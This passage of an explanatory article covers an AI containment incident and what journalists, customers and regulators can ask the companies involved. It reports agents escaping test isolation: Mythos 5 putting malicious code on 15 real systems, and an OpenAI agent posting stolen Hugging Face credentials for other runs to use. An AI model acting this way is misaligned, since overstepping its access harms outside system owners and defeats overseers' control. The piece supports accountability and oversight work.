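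The total of 141,006 runs could also mislead, because some of them may not have had an open connection. If only 1,000 did (an invented figure), the failure rate among those exposed runs would be 6 in 1,000, about 141 times the headline rate.

The true rate, whatever it is, is a poor measure of harm, since a single run by Mythos 5 put malicious code on 15 real systems in about an hour. Developers also repeat these tests so often that they should expect even rare events to happen.

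Runs can also affect each other, which makes the past rate a poor guide to the future. On 10 July one OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could pick them up. A rate calculated from an ordinary week would not have helped predict the mass attack that followed. To judge harm, it is better to count the organisations affected, list what the model took or changed, and establish how long it had access.

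### What to ask a company

On 31 July, US House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and raised its apparent failure to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. Representative Greg Casar asked for logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring him to its conference talk, its blog post and the outside research. In a second letter, published by his office, Casar called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs.

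Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions and demanded records of OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures and whether changes to OpenAI's Astra model make its behaviour harder to monitor, TechSpot reports.

Asking for a specific record, as Casar and Hawley did, is better than asking for an explanation. The best records are those the company made before anyone knew about the incident, because it can't have written them with the questioner in mind. A company may still refuse, as Casar found. It may have good reasons, such as an unrepaired flaw or a victim's privacy, but it can usually black out those details, confirm that the record exists and give its date. If a company has no record of a connection test,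 it probably didn't run one.

Journalists can ask all the questions below, but they will often get only a yes or no and a date. Large customers can require some of the documents as a condition of a contract, and regulators may be able to compel companies to hand over the rest.

| Question | Document that would answer it | Who has the best chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests, machines and dates does the word "isolated" cover, and does it include contractors' tests? | The approved test plan, with its version and date | Customer |
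| What could the test machines contact on the day of the run? | The network rules in force that day and the log of outgoing connections | Regulator |
| Did anyone try to get out before the test began? | The dated result of a connection test or a trial attack | Customer |
| Could one run leave anything where another could read it? | The list of shared services and the permissions of each shared login | Regulator |
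| Who checked the contractor's settings? | The contract's division of duties and a signed record of the actual configuration | Customer |
| Who saw the first alert, and what did they decide? | The incident record, with times and names of roles | Regulator |
| How many similar alerts turned out to be harmless? | The alert statistics for the preceding months | Regulator |
| Who approved the restart, and what did they know? | The restart decision and the evidence attached to it | Regulator |
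| How did the company search for other incidents, and how many might it have missed? | The search method, with results from a hand-checked sample of cleared runs | Journalist |
| Whose systems did the models enter, and when did the company tell the owners? | A dated list of affected systems and the notices sent, with names removed | Journalist |
| Did the company report the incident to an authority? | The filing receipt, showing the date of discovery and the date of the report | Regulator |
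| What could outside reviewers not see or publish? | The agreement with the reviewers and a list of redactions, with reasons | Journalist |
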